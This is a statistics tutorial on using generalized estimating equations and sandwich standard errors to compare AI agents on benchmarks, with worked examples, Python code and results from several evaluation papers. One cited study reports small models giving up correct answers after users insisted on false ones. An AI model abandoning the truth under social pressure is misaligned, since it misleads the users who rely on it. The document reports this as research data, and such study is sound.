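In the four-question example, the multiplication reduces to dividing the sum of each question's residuals by $1+2\alpha$. With $\mu=0.5$ and $\alpha=1/3$, question 2 has residuals of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to 0.5, so it contributes $0.5/(5/3)=0.3$. Questions 1, 3 and 4 contribute 0.9, −0.3 and −0.9. The four contributions sum to zero, so $\mu=0.5$ is the solution. At $\mu=0.6$ they would sum to −0.72, which is negative because the predicted rate would be too high.

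The divisor $1+2\alpha$ is the same for every question, so the estimate is 0.5 for any permitted value of $\alpha$. The working correlation can affect the estimate when questions have different numbers of trials or when predictors vary within a question.

### Fitting the regression step by step

The value of $\alpha$ is usually unknown, and estimating it requires residuals, which depend on the coefficients. The software therefore alternates between the two. *Generalized Estimating Equations*, a page in the 1999 manual for the statistics package SAS, sets out essentially this procedure:

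1. Fit an ordinary logistic regression as if all trials were independent.
2. Subtract each predicted success rate from the score and divide by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{v(\mu)}$. The results are the Pearson residuals.
3. Multiply the Pearson residuals of trials in the same cluster in pairs, and estimate the working correlation from the products.
4. Build each $V_i$ from the new correlation and update the coefficients.
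5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the coefficients stop changing.
6. Calculate the sandwich variance from the final coefficients.

If the analyst chooses the independence structure, there is no correlation to estimate, so the first fit is the solution and only the last step remains.

In the example, step 1 gives a success rate of 0.5. The standard deviation of a score is then also 0.5, so each pass has a Pearson residual of 1 and each failure a residual of −1. The product of two trials' residuals is 1 if their results match and −1 if they differ. All three pairs in question 1 match, so its products sum to 3. In question 2, one pair matches and two differ, so the sum is −1. By symmetry, question 3 also gives −1 and question 4 gives 3. The total is 4 over 12 pairs, so the estimated exchangeable correlation is 1/3.

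Software may report a slightly different number. The SAS formula adjusts the divisors for the number of coefficients and gives 0.319 on these data. The analysis of variance estimator used earlier for the ICC gives 0.44. It is higher because it divides the spread of the question averages by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which matters a lot with four questions but very little with 400.

The update in step 4 is

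$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\beta_{\text{old}}+\left(\sum_i D_i'V_i^{-1}D_i\right)^{-1}\sum_i D_i'V_i^{-1}(Y_i-\mu_i)$$

The last sum is the left side of the estimating equation, so the coefficients stop changing when it reaches zero. The matrix in brackets measures how quickly that sum changes with the coefficients, and multiplying the sum by the inverse of this matrix converts it into a change in the coefficients.

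In the example, the update leaves $\beta_0$ at zero because the first fit was already the solution. Starting instead from a success rate of 0.6 shows how the step works. The log-odds are then 0.405, the estimating equation evaluates to −0.72 and the bracket is 1.728. The step is $-0.72/1.728=-0.417$, which takes the log-odds to −0.011 and the success rate to 0.497. A second step brings the success rate almost exactly to 0.5.

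This procedure does not always reach a solution. An agent that fails every trial has log-odds of minus infinity, so its coefficient keeps falling for as long as the software runs. More generally, a predictor may perfectly separate the passes from the failures, which is called complete separation. *Jeffreys-Type Penalized GEE for Correlated Binary Data with an Odds-Ratio Parameterization* (2026) includes simulations of this case with 10,000 data sets per configuration, and ordinary GEE converged on none of them.

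### The sandwich variance

The estimated coefficients differ from the true ones because the questions and trials are a sample. To see by how much, let $U_i=D_i'V_i^{-1}(Y_i-\mu_i)$ be the contribution of question $i$ to the estimating equation, and let $B=\sum_i D_i'V_i^{-1}D_i$ be the steepness matrix from the update. At the true coefficients the contributions do not sum exactly to zero. The fitted coefficients must move away from the truth to make them do so, by approximately

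$$\hat\beta-\beta\approx B^{-1}\sum_i U_i$$

The variance of the coefficients therefore depends on the variance of a sum of contributions. If questions are independent, that variance is the sum of the separate variances, with no terms that link one question to another. Each contribution has a mean of zero at the true coefficients, so its square is an estimate of its variance. Putting these together gives

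$$\widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}(\hat\beta)=B^{-1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_iU_i'\right)B^{-1}$$

The sandwich variance gets its name from its formula, in which two copies of $B^{-1}$ enclose the observed variation like slices of bread. Statisticians also call it the robust or empirical variance.

The calculation for the example is short enough to do on the scale of success rates:

| Question | Residuals | Sum | Sum squared |
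|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| Total | | 0 | 5.00 |

The average is the sum of the scores divided by 12, so its standard error is $\sqrt{5}/12=0.186$. The pooled standard error of 0.144 was too small by a factor of 1.29, the square root of the design effect $1+2\times\tfrac13=\tfrac53$.

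Squaring the sum of the residuals for a question multiplies each residual by itself and by every other residual on that question. In the example, the squares of the 12 residuals add up to 3, and using only those gives $\sqrt{3}/12=0.144$, the pooled standard error. The other 24 products, which pair different trials on the same question, add up to 2. Including them raises the standard error to $\sqrt{3+2}/12=0.186$.

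The sandwich formula leaves out the remaining 108 products, which pair trials on different questions. Independent questions have a true covariance of zero, so these products carry no information about the variance. Including them would make the estimated variance zero for any data, because residuals around a fitted mean sum to zero. In this example they add up to −5, and the estimate would be $3+2-5=0$.

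The cluster identifier determines which products the software keeps, which pairs enter the estimate of $\alpha$, and which trials share a $V_i$. The argument is `groups` in statsmodels, a statistics library for Python, and `id` in geepack. An analyst who supplies the row number puts every trial in its own cluster and gets the pooled standard error, still labelled "robust". Halekoh and his co-authors analyse a trial of a respiratory treatment at two centres as a worked example, and they combine the centre and patient number to form the identifier. An analyst who merges two benchmarks must similarly relabel the questions.

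One question provides a very poor estimate of its own covariance matrix. The residuals on question 2 are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and their products imply a correlation of 1 between the first two trials and −1 between each of those and the third. Heagerty says residual products are poor estimates in general, but explains that the method only needs a good estimate of their total over all clusters, which here are questions. The errors average out over many independent questions, but not over many trials on a few questions, because each question still supplies only one contribution to the total.

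### Log-odds and question means

Regression software normally reports the standard error of a coefficient, which here is on the log-odds scale. A small change in the log-odds changes the success rate by $\mu(1-\mu)$ times as much, which is 0.25 times as much when the rate is one half. A standard error of 0.186 for the success rate therefore corresponds to a standard error of $0.186/0.25\approx0.745$ for $\beta_0$.

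The matrix formula gives the same result. With $\alpha=1/3$, the contributions of the four questions are 0.9, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.9, and their squares add up to 1.8. The steepness $B$ is also 1.8. The variance is $1.8/1.8^2=0.556$, and its square root is 0.745.

A 95% interval on the log-odds scale runs from −1.46 to 1.46, which converts to success rates of 0.19 to 0.81. An interval calculated directly from the standard error of 0.186 runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The two differ because the conversion is nonlinear. The converted interval always stays between 0 and 1, but neither interval is trustworthy with only four questions.

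For a single agent, the sandwich variance is nearly the same as the variance Miller recommends calculating from question averages. The averages in the example are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and their squared deviations from 0.5 add up to 0.556. Miller's formula divides this sum by $n(n-1)=12$ and takes the square root, which gives a standard error of 0.215. The sandwich formula divides by $n^2=16$ and gives 0.186. When all questions have the same number of trials, Miller's standard error is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, which is 1.15 for four questions and 1.005 for 100.

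Packages follow different conventions on this point. According to its manual, statsmodels gives the same robust standard errors as the R package gee, and multiplying them by $\sqrt{N/(N-g)}$, where $N$ is the number of rows and $g$ the average cluster size, gives those of Stata, another statistics package. In the example the factor is $\sqrt{12/9}$, which turns 0.186 into 0.215. Miller derives a clustered formula from the same products of residuals, for benchmarks whose questions come in related groups. Applied to trials within questions, it gives 0.191, because it uses the $n-1$ style of divisor for the squared residuals but not for the products of different residuals. An evaluator who can't reproduce a published standard error on a small benchmark should check for these differences first.

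Most packages also offer a "naive" or model-based variance, $B^{-1}$, which is calculated as if the working covariance were the true one. In the example, the sandwich standard error is 0.745 under both working structures. The model-based standard error is the same under the exchangeable structure, where $B$ is 1.8 and $\sqrt{1/1.8}=0.745$. Under the independence structure, $B$ is 3 and the model-based standard error is 0.577, which is the pooled error of 0.144 converted to log-odds.

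### One clustering, different corrections

The sandwich formula can change the standard errors of different coefficients by different amounts, even in the same data. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* fitted logistic GEEs clustered by question, with eight responses in each cluster. Of its 433 questions, 171 depend on a figure. After adjusting for discipline, the odds of a correct answer on those questions were 0.30 times the odds on text-only questions (interval 0.21 to 0.43). The odds ratio for Persian against English was 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06).

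On the log-odds scale, these intervals imply standard errors of about 0.18 for figures and 0.056 for language. Treating all the responses as independent would have given roughly 0.08 for each. Accounting for clustering more than doubled the standard error for figures and reduced the standard error for language by more than a quarter.

The difference arises because all eight responses to a question share its difficulty and either all have a figure or all lack one. The study therefore has 433 independent pieces of evidence about figures, and the products of residuals add up. But every question appears in both languages, so its difficulty largely cancels when the languages are compared, as it does when an evaluator subtracts two agents' scores question by question.

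In the respiratory trial that Halekoh and colleagues analyse, each of the 111 patients received either the drug or a placebo for all four visits, so treatment is also constant within each cluster. The estimated coefficient for placebo was −1.32 whether or not the analysis accounted for clustering, but accounting for it raised the standard error from 0.24 to 0.38.

### Why the coefficients survive a wrong working correlation

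Liang and Zeger expected that analysts would often guess the correlation wrongly. They proved that the estimated coefficients are still consistent, meaning that the probability of their falling within any given distance of the true values approaches one as the number of clusters grows.

The argument rests on the residuals. If the regression equation for the mean is right, the expected score equals $\mu$ at the true coefficients, so the expected residual is zero. Multiplying it by a weight leaves it at zero:

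$$E\left[D_i'V_i^{-1}(Y_i-\mu_i)\right]=D_i'V_i^{-1}\left(E[Y_i]-\mu_i\right)=0$$

This holds whatever correlation the analyst puts into $V_i$. As the number of questions grows, the average contribution at the true coefficients approaches zero by the law of large numbers. The fitted coefficients make the average exactly zero, so they approach the true ones.

In the population of one hard and one easy question, the marginal mean is 0.35, so the average residual is −0.15 on the hard question and 0.45 on the easy one. The evaluator draws the hard question three times as often, so the expected residual over the population is $0.75\times(-0.15)+0.25\times0.45=0$. Multiplying both residuals by the same weight keeps it at zero, but a weight that depended on the question's difficulty would not. This is why the reason for any missing trials matters.

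The sandwich variance is consistent for a similar reason. It uses the observed variation in the clusters' contributions to the estimating equation, so it includes the effect of whatever correlation the trials have. The model-based variance relies on the assumed correlation and can be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

*Strong consistency and optimality for generalized estimating equations with stochastic covariates* (2017) confirms, under more general conditions, that a consistent solution for the coefficients exists whether or not the working correlation is accurate. However, the original theorem requires the estimate of $\alpha$ to converge as the number of clusters grows. According to Chaganty and Joe (2004), Crowder objected in 1995 that the working correlation is not properly defined when its assumed form is wrong, so there may be no true $\alpha$ for the estimate to approach. *Robust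 Inference for Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2024) repeats the concern and notes that an independence structure avoids it because it has no $\alpha$ to estimate.

The objection is weaker for ordinary repeated trials with an exchangeable structure, where the estimate averages the residual products over all pairs of trials on the same question. If the questions are drawn independently and have equal numbers of trials, this average approaches a definite value even when the true correlations differ between pairs. That value need not equal the correlation for any particular pair.

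Any correlation structure other than independence can also bias the coefficients themselves, because its weights mix the residual of one trial with the predictors of another. *A Note on Marginal Linear Regression with Correlated Response Data* discusses a condition that Pepe and Anderson identified for avoiding this bias. The expected score on a trial, given its own predictors, must stay the same when the analyst also takes account of the predictors of the other trials in the cluster. A column for the agent normally satisfies this condition, because the evaluator fixes in advance which agents attempt each question. A column for the number of tokens used on each trial probably doesn't, because a very long first attempt suggests a hard question and so predicts failure on the second attempt, even if the second attempt is short. Independence is the safer choice for predictors of this kind.

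Consistency describes what happens as the number of questions grows without limit, so it does not guarantee an accurate estimate or a reliable interval from a small benchmark. A consistent estimate may also be less precise than it could be, because a working correlation closer to the truth can reduce the variance of the coefficients, sometimes by a lot. Finally, consistency concerns only the quantity that the regression defines. In the four-question example, the standard error of 0.186 applies to the population of questions. For the fixed list of four it would be 0.118, so the ordinary sandwich formula would overstate the uncertainty.

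### What the method assumes

An analyst who uses the sandwich variance doesn't have to know the true correlation or assume that question difficulties follow a normal distribution. Four assumptions remain:

- The regression equation for the mean is correct. An equation with a separate coefficient for each agent, and nothing else, can match any set of average success rates. An equation that makes the log-odds fall in a straight line with the length of a task can be wrong, and no choice of working correlation will repair it.
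- Clusters are independent. Trials on the same question may be correlated in any way, but a trial on one question must be uncorrelated with trials on others, which fails if, for example, several questions come from the same template.
- There are many clusters. Heagerty puts the minimum at 40. Regressions with many coefficients need more: the proof of consistency in *GEE analysis of clustered binary data with diverging number of covariates* (2011) lets the number of coefficients grow, but only if its square becomes negligible compared with the number of clusters.
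- Missing trials are unrelated to outcomes. Liang and Zeger require data to be missing completely at random, so that whether a score is missing cannot depend on earlier scores. A server failure that strikes trials at random is harmless, but a time limit that removes mostly the hard questions' trials is not.

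## How is the regression set up to compare several agents?

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, published in November 2026, has a typical layout for comparing several models. It tested four models on 433 multiple-choice questions in electrical and computer engineering. Each model was asked every question in two languages, giving 866 scored responses per model. All the responses came through a web interface that may also have searched for sources.

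| Model | Correct | Success rate | Odds | Odds ratio to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 692 | 79.9% | 3.98 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 679 | 78.4% | 3.63 | 0.91 |
| Grok 4 | 621 | 71.7% | 2.53 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 617 | 71.2% | 2.48 | 0.62 |

### One indicator per agent

An indicator is a column that is 1 in one agent's rows and 0 in all the others. The regression needs an indicator for every agent except one, which serves as the reference. With GPT-5 as the reference, the equation is

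$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_{\text{Gemini}}+\beta_2x_{\text{Grok}}+\beta_3x_{\text{Claude}}$$

All three indicators are 0 in GPT-5's rows, so $\beta_0$ is GPT-5's log-odds, 1.381. The other coefficients are −0.091, −0.450 and −0.473, and raising $e$ to each gives the odds ratios in the table. If we added a fourth indicator for GPT-5, we couldn't determine the coefficients uniquely, because the four indicators would add up to 1 in every row, the same as the intercept column.

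To compare two agents when neither is the reference, the analyst subtracts their coefficients. For Claude and Grok the result is −0.023, an odds ratio of 0.98. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_3-\hat\beta_2)=\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_3)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_2)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\beta_3,\hat\beta_2)$$

The covariance matters because both coefficients are measured relative to GPT-5 and so share its sampling error. The two intervals the software prints each compare one agent with GPT-5, so they cannot show whether Claude and Grok differ. The analyst can take the covariance from the sandwich matrix or refit the regression with Grok as the reference. Changing the reference changes the coefficients but not the fitted success rates or any comparison between agents.

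### From odds ratios to success rates

Someone choosing an agent usually wants to know each agent's success rate. If the equation contains only agent indicators, each rate follows directly from the coefficients, as it did for agents A and B.

If the equation has other predictors, the predicted difference between two agents varies from row to row, and the analyst has to average it, usually by standardisation. The analyst predicts the success rate for every row as if the first agent had produced it, averages the predictions, does the same for the second agent, and subtracts one average from the other.

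Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, used standardisation to compare two conditions. They ran three agents on eight tasks in a reconstructed pharmaceutical company. In one condition, the agent could open everything the employee could see, often hundreds of files. In the other, it got about nine files that an expert had picked for the task. The GEE used condition and agent as predictors, with observations clustered by task. The standardised success rates were 68.0% with all the files and 76.7% with the selection, a difference of 8.7 percentage points (interval 1.0 to 15.6) and an odds ratio of about 1.5.

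The difference also needs its own standard error. The delta method can provide one by multiplying the sandwich matrix on both sides by the rates at which the difference changes with each coefficient. Hua and Lian instead resampled whole tasks 10,000 times and refitted the regression each time. They warn that intervals from only eight tasks may not have the stated coverage.

### Why all agents' trials on a question share a cluster

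Questions that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for others. Trials by different agents on the same question are therefore correlated, and the sandwich formula includes that correlation only if the trials are in the same cluster. If each pair of question and agent has its own cluster, the formula treats different agents' trials on the same question as uncorrelated.

For two agents with $K$ trials each on $n$ questions, let $\rho_w$ be the correlation between two trials by the same agent on the same question, and $\rho_b$ the correlation between trials by different agents on the same question. Suppose the agents have the same accuracy, so that a single trial by either has variance $\sigma^2=p(1-p)$, and the same $\rho_w$. The variance of one agent's average on a question is then the same as before:

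$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_{iA})=\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\left[1+(K-1)\rho_w\right]$$

The covariance between the two agents' averages involves $K^2$ pairs of trials, one from each agent. Every pair has covariance $\rho_b\sigma^2$, and the averages divide the sum by $K^2$, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat p_{iA},\hat p_{iB})=\rho_b\sigma^2$$

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Dividing by $n$ for the average over independent questions gives

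$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_A-\hat p_B)=\frac{2\sigma^2}{nK}\left[1+(K-1)\rho_w-K\rho_b\right]$$

The factor outside the bracket is the variance for independent trials, and the bracket is the design effect for the difference. Correlation within an agent raises the design effect, and correlation between agents lowers it.

Take 100 questions, five trials per agent on each, both accuracies near 0.60 and $\rho_w=0.6$. These are the standard errors of the difference for two values of $\rho_b$:

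| Treatment of the trials | $\rho_b=0.3$ | $\rho_b=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| One cluster per question and agent | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| One cluster per question (correct) | 0.043 | 0.029 |

Treating all the trials as independent can therefore make the interval too narrow or too wide. If $\rho_b$ is 0.3 and the agents differ by 7 points, the independent calculation puts the difference 2.3 standard errors from zero, but the correct figure is 1.6. If $\rho_b$ is 0.5 and they differ by 6 points, it gives 1.9 instead of 2.0, so its interval includes zero when the correct one would just exclude it. The two errors cancel at $\rho_b=0.48$, where the bracket equals 1. Using separate clusters for each agent makes the interval too wide in both columns.

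When the agents are equally accurate and equally consistent, $\rho_b$ is $\rho_w$ times the correlation between their success rates across questions. With $\rho_w=0.6$, a $\rho_b$ of 0.3 means that correlation is 0.5, and a $\rho_b$ of 0.5 means it is 0.83. With unlimited trials, the variance of the difference would fall to $2\sigma^2(\rho_w-\rho_b)/n$, so repeats are most useful when the agents tend to fail the same questions. Going from one trial to five reduces the standard error from 0.049 to 0.029 at $\rho_b=0.5$, but only from 0.058 to 0.043 at $\rho_b=0.3$.

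The doctoral exam results resemble the case with $\rho_b=0.5$. GPT-5 answered 62 questions correctly in only one of the two languages, and Gemini answered 59 that way, which implies that the correlation between a model's two responses is about 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.60 for Gemini. The published intervals imply a correlation of about 0.52 between responses by different models. The standard error of the difference between GPT-5 and Gemini is about 1.4 points, but would be 2.0 if the responses were independent.

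Miller derives the same reduction in variance from subtracting two models' scores question by question, but makes an arithmetic error in the example. The two models' scores have no trial noise, a variance of 1/12 each and a correlation of 0.5. Miller writes that pairing lowers the variance of the difference by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. The covariance is 1/24, and subtracting it twice from 1/6 leaves 1/12, so pairing halves the variance. The paper also uses 1/9 to calculate that detecting a three-point difference with 80% probability takes 969 questions. The correct number under the same assumptions is 727.

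### A fit in Python

This code uses statsmodels to fit the GEE to the invented benchmark. The first lines rebuild the 48 rows from the number of passes per question.

```python
import pandas as pd
import statsmodels.api as sm
import statsmodels.formula.api as smf

passes = {"A": [4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0],
          "B": [4, 3, 1, 2, 0, 0]}
rows = [{"question": q, "agent": a, "score": int(k < m)}
        for a, counts in passes.items()
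        for q, m in enumerate(counts, start=1)
        for k in range(4)]
data = pd.DataFrame(rows)

model = smf.gee("score ~ agent", groups="question", data=data,
                family=sm.families.Binomial(),
                cov_struct=sm.cov_struct.Exchangeable())
fit = model.fit(cov_type="robust")
print(fit.summary())
```

The formula creates the indicators automatically and uses the first agent in alphabetical order as the reference. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how fairly sets of suggested answers help different groups, uses the same exchangeable structure and robust standard errors. An exchangeable structure assumes that $\rho_w$ and $\rho_b$ are equal. The sandwich variance does not depend on this assumption, which rarely holds.

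The summary should show the same intercept and coefficient as the earlier logistic regression, 0.3365 and −0.6729. The coefficient is in the row `agent[T.B]`, with a standard error of 0.313. The standard error is easy to check by hand because $p(1-p)$ is 0.243 for both agents. On the six questions, B passed 0, 1, 2, 0, 1 and 0 fewer trials than A. The squared deviations of these numbers from their mean add up to 3.33. The square root of that sum, divided by $24\times0.243$, is 0.313.

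Multiplying 0.313 by 0.243 gives a standard error of 0.076 for the difference in success rates. Miller's formula gave 0.083 because it divides by $n-1$. Changing only the `groups` argument has a large effect:

| Cluster | Standard error, log-odds | Standard error, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.313 | 0.076 |
| Each row separately | 0.586 | 0.142 |
| Question and agent together | 0.885 | 0.215 |

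The coefficients are the same in all three fits, so nothing in the output warns of a wrong choice.

### Testing several agents at once

With $G$ agents there are $G(G-1)/2$ pairs to compare, which is 6 for four agents and 45 for ten. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one grows with the number of tests. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six uncorrected tests gave a false alarm in 19.2% of 2,000 simulations. Independent tests would have given a rate of 26.5%, but tests that share a model are correlated.

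A joint Wald test asks first whether there is any difference at all. Let $\hat\beta_a$ be the list of $G-1$ agent coefficients and $\hat C$ their sandwich covariance matrix. The test statistic is

$$W=\hat\beta_a'\,\hat C^{-1}\,\hat\beta_a$$

If all the agents have the same success rate and there are many questions, $W$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom. With two agents, $W$ is the squared ratio of the coefficient to its standard error. $W$ does not depend on which agent is the reference. In the exam study, the GEE gave $W=38.1$ with three degrees of freedom, far above the 5% threshold of 7.8, so the four models were not equally accurate.

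The joint test cannot show which models differ, so the analyst tests the models in pairs and corrects the p-values for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by that number. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and is never less powerful. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value would be lower than the one before it, it is raised to match.

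The exam study averaged each model's score over the two languages, tested the differences question by question and applied Holm's method to the six pairwise comparisons. GPT-5 and Gemini each scored 6.7 to 8.7 points higher than Grok and Claude, with adjusted p-values of 0.001 or less. There was no clear order within either pair. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 1.5 points (interval −1.4 to 4.3), and Holm's method doubled their p-value from about 0.30 to 0.59 because it was the second largest of the six. Grok and Claude differed by 0.5 points, with an adjusted p-value of 0.78.

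The correction can change a published ranking. Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and only three did afterwards. The analysis used linear models rather than a GEE, but it has the same problem of multiple tests.

Holm's method becomes strict when there are hundreds of tests. Leelar, Chorasiya and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer*, made 252 comparisons between asking a model for code directly and first giving it one of several reasoning prompts or control texts. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of findings that are false, rather than the chance of getting any false findings at all. None of the 252 differences was significant after the correction. Without it, about 13 would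 have appeared significant by chance if the prompts had no effect.

### What else belongs in the equation

An equation with only agent indicators can match every agent's average success rate, but that average depends on the mix of questions. GPT-5 led Claude by 1.5 points on text-only exam questions (84.4% to 82.8%) and by 19.6 points on questions with a figure (73.1% to 53.5%). Its overall lead was 8.7 points because 39% of the questions had a figure. If only 10% had, the lead would have been about 3.3 points.

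To capture this pattern, the equation needs interactions as well as a column for figures. An interaction is a product of two columns, here an agent indicator and the figure column, that lets the effect of figures differ between agents. Without interactions, the equation assumes that a figure multiplies every agent's odds by the same number. A joint test of the interactions in the exam study rejected that assumption ($W=26.7$, three degrees of freedom).

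The study's results for discipline show that a shared coefficient can mislead. The pooled odds ratio for electrical against computer engineering was 0.70, but each agent's success rates imply odds ratios of about 1.1 for GPT-5 and 0.5 for Claude. Much of the apparent weakness in electrical engineering came from figures, which appear in 61% of its questions and 23% of those in computer engineering. Adjusting for figures raised the odds ratio to 1.10 (interval 0.77 to 1.56).

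Whether an interaction is needed also depends on the scale. In *WorkWorlds*, the expert's selection of files raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5 by 6.3 percentage points, GPT-5.6 Sol by 7.0 and Grok 4.6 by 12.8. The odds ratios are about 1.6, 1.4 and 1.9. Claude gained slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol in points but more in odds, because it started from a higher rate. A logistic equation without interactions assumes the same odds ratio for every agent, which generally means unequal gains in points.

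Difficulty terms also change the meaning of the agents' odds ratio, even when every agent attempts the same questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Agent A passes 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, while agent B passes 80% and 31%. B's odds of passing are about 0.44 times A's in each half. Over the whole benchmark, the pass rates are 70% and 55%, which gives an odds ratio of 0.53. Both ratios are correct, but a regression with a difficulty column estimates the first and one without it estimates the second. Differences in success rate do not have this problem, since the gaps of 10 and 19 points average to the overall gap of about 15. This is a good reason to report standardised differences whenever the regression includes terms other than those for the agents.

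Columns recorded during the trial need more caution. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* adds the number of generated tokens to its regression to test whether extra computation explains the effect of the experimental conditions. This is a reasonable follow-up question, but the new coefficient compares conditions at equal token counts. If one agent succeeds more often because it works for longer, adjusting for tokens removes part of the advantage the evaluator wanted to measure. Liu and colleagues adjust for how often the model picked an answer from the suggested set, which has the same problem because the suggestions affect that choice.

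### One odds ratio for five models

*Knowledge After Collapse*, also from November 2026, pools results that differ widely between models. A model first answered two wordings of a factual question correctly. The user then insisted on a particular false answer in up to four messages. If the model adopted it, the experimenters saved the conversation and asked the question again in five versions of it. One kept the full history, three removed or replaced parts of the pressure, and one was a fresh conversation. Five small Qwen and Llama models produced 126 such conversations, which gave 630 answers. A sixth version, used only when the model had given in to an appeal to authority, added five answers, for a total of 635.

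The GEE for these answers uses an exchangeable working correlation. Its odds ratio of 0.055 (interval 0.023 to 0.130) compares the full history with a fresh conversation, so it reflects a change of context rather than a difference between agents.

The models gave 68 correct answers out of 126 (54.0%) with the full history and 114 out of 126 (90.5%) in a fresh conversation. Those rates imply an odds ratio of 0.12, about twice the reported one. The reported ratio is further from 1 because it holds the model and dataset fixed, and the models differ greatly, as the easy and hard questions above did. The published coefficients roughly reproduce both average rates. For most readers, the drop of 36.5 percentage points is a more useful summary than the odds ratio.

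Even that average hides most of the pattern:

| Model | Conversations | Correct, full history | Correct, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46 | 7 | 42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 31 | 27 | 29 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 23 | 21 | 21 |

Llama 3B accounts for 35 of the 46 additional correct answers, and only its difference remained significant after Holm's correction. According to the paper, 0.055 is not an effect common to every model. A joint test of the interactions between history and model gave a p-value of 0.14, but it covered 16 coefficients with few conversations for some models, so it could easily have missed a real interaction. The full interaction model was also unstable because some combinations had only correct answers.

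The model coefficients in this regression are also a poor basis for ranking the models. The odds for Qwen 9B were 63 times those for Llama 3B, but the regression includes each model only on questions that it first answered correctly and then got wrong under pressure. The set of questions therefore differs between models and depends partly on each model's own behaviour.

Neither of these two studies has repeated trials under identical conditions in its GEE data. In the exam study, the eight responses in each cluster all differ in model or language. The answers to between 14% and 20% of questions changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, when the language changed, but one run per condition is not enough to separate the effect of language from ordinary variation between runs. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, each cluster covers one question and contains the different versions of the conversation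 for every model that adopted the false answer. By contrast, Hua and Lian ran each agent on each task four times with all the files and twice with each of two experts' selections of files.

*Knowledge After Collapse* checked repeatability separately by sending 276 requests three times each, and the three outputs were always identical. But when the experimenters later reran the full-history condition for Llama 3B with a corrected request format, the model gave 16 correct answers out of 46 instead of 7. The GEE's interval for the odds ratio does not account for that kind of change, because all 635 answers came from the original run.

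## How much does the working correlation matter?

In the simplest comparison, every agent attempts every question the same number of times and the regression contains only agent indicators. Independence and exchangeable working correlations then give the same estimates and sandwich standard errors. In other designs, the choice can change the estimates or their precision, or stop the software from reaching a solution.

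### Four structures

Suppose agents A and B each make two trials on a question, in the order A1, A2, B1, B2. The independence structure has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The exchangeable structure is

$$R_{\text{exch}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&\alpha&\alpha&\alpha\\\alpha&1&\alpha&\alpha\\\alpha&\alpha&1&\alpha\\\alpha&\alpha&\alpha&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A block structure has one value for two trials by the same agent and another for trials by different agents. An unstructured matrix has a separate value for every pair:

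$$R_{\text{block}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho_w&\rho_b&\rho_b\\\rho_w&1&\rho_b&\rho_b\\\rho_b&\rho_b&1&\rho_w\\\rho_b&\rho_b&\rho_w&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad R_{\text{unstr}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&r_{12}&r_{13}&r_{14}\\r_{12}&1&r_{23}&r_{24}\\r_{13}&r_{23}&1&r_{34}\\r_{14}&r_{24}&r_{34}&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The block structure is the most realistic of the four for repeated trials. In the invented benchmark of six questions, averaging the products of Pearson residuals gives 0.43 for pairs of trials by the same agent ($\rho_w$), 0.50 for pairs by different agents ($\rho_b$) and 0.47 for all pairs. Shared difficulty cannot make $\rho_b$ larger than $\rho_w$ when the agents are equally accurate and equally consistent, so the higher estimate for different agents is probably noise from having so few questions.

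The unstructured matrix is a poor choice for most benchmarks. With eight trials per question it has 28 correlations to estimate, and Liang and Zeger considered it useful only when each cluster has few observations. Their estimator averages one matrix of residual products per question. With only six questions, the resulting 8-by-8 matrix has no inverse, and the estimating equation needs one. Estimating a separate correlation for each pair of trials is also meaningless when trial numbers are arbitrary.

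### Why trial order rarely matters

An autoregressive structure, often written AR(1), sets the correlation between trials $k$ and $l$ to $\alpha^{|k-l|}$. With $\alpha=0.5$, neighbouring trials have a correlation of 0.5 and the first and fourth have 0.125. This suits repeated measurements of a patient whose health drifts between visits. The difficulty of a benchmark question doesn't drift, so trials 1 and 4 are as strongly correlated as trials 1 and 2. Trials run in parallel may not even have an order.

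The structure also makes the estimate depend on how the trials are numbered. For one agent with four trials per question and $\alpha=0.5$, the estimating equation gives the first and last trials twice the weight of the middle two. Agent A scored 1, 1, 0 and 1 on question 3, so its unweighted average was 0.75 and its weighted average was 0.83. If the failure had been trial 4 instead of trial 3, the weighted average would have been 0.67.

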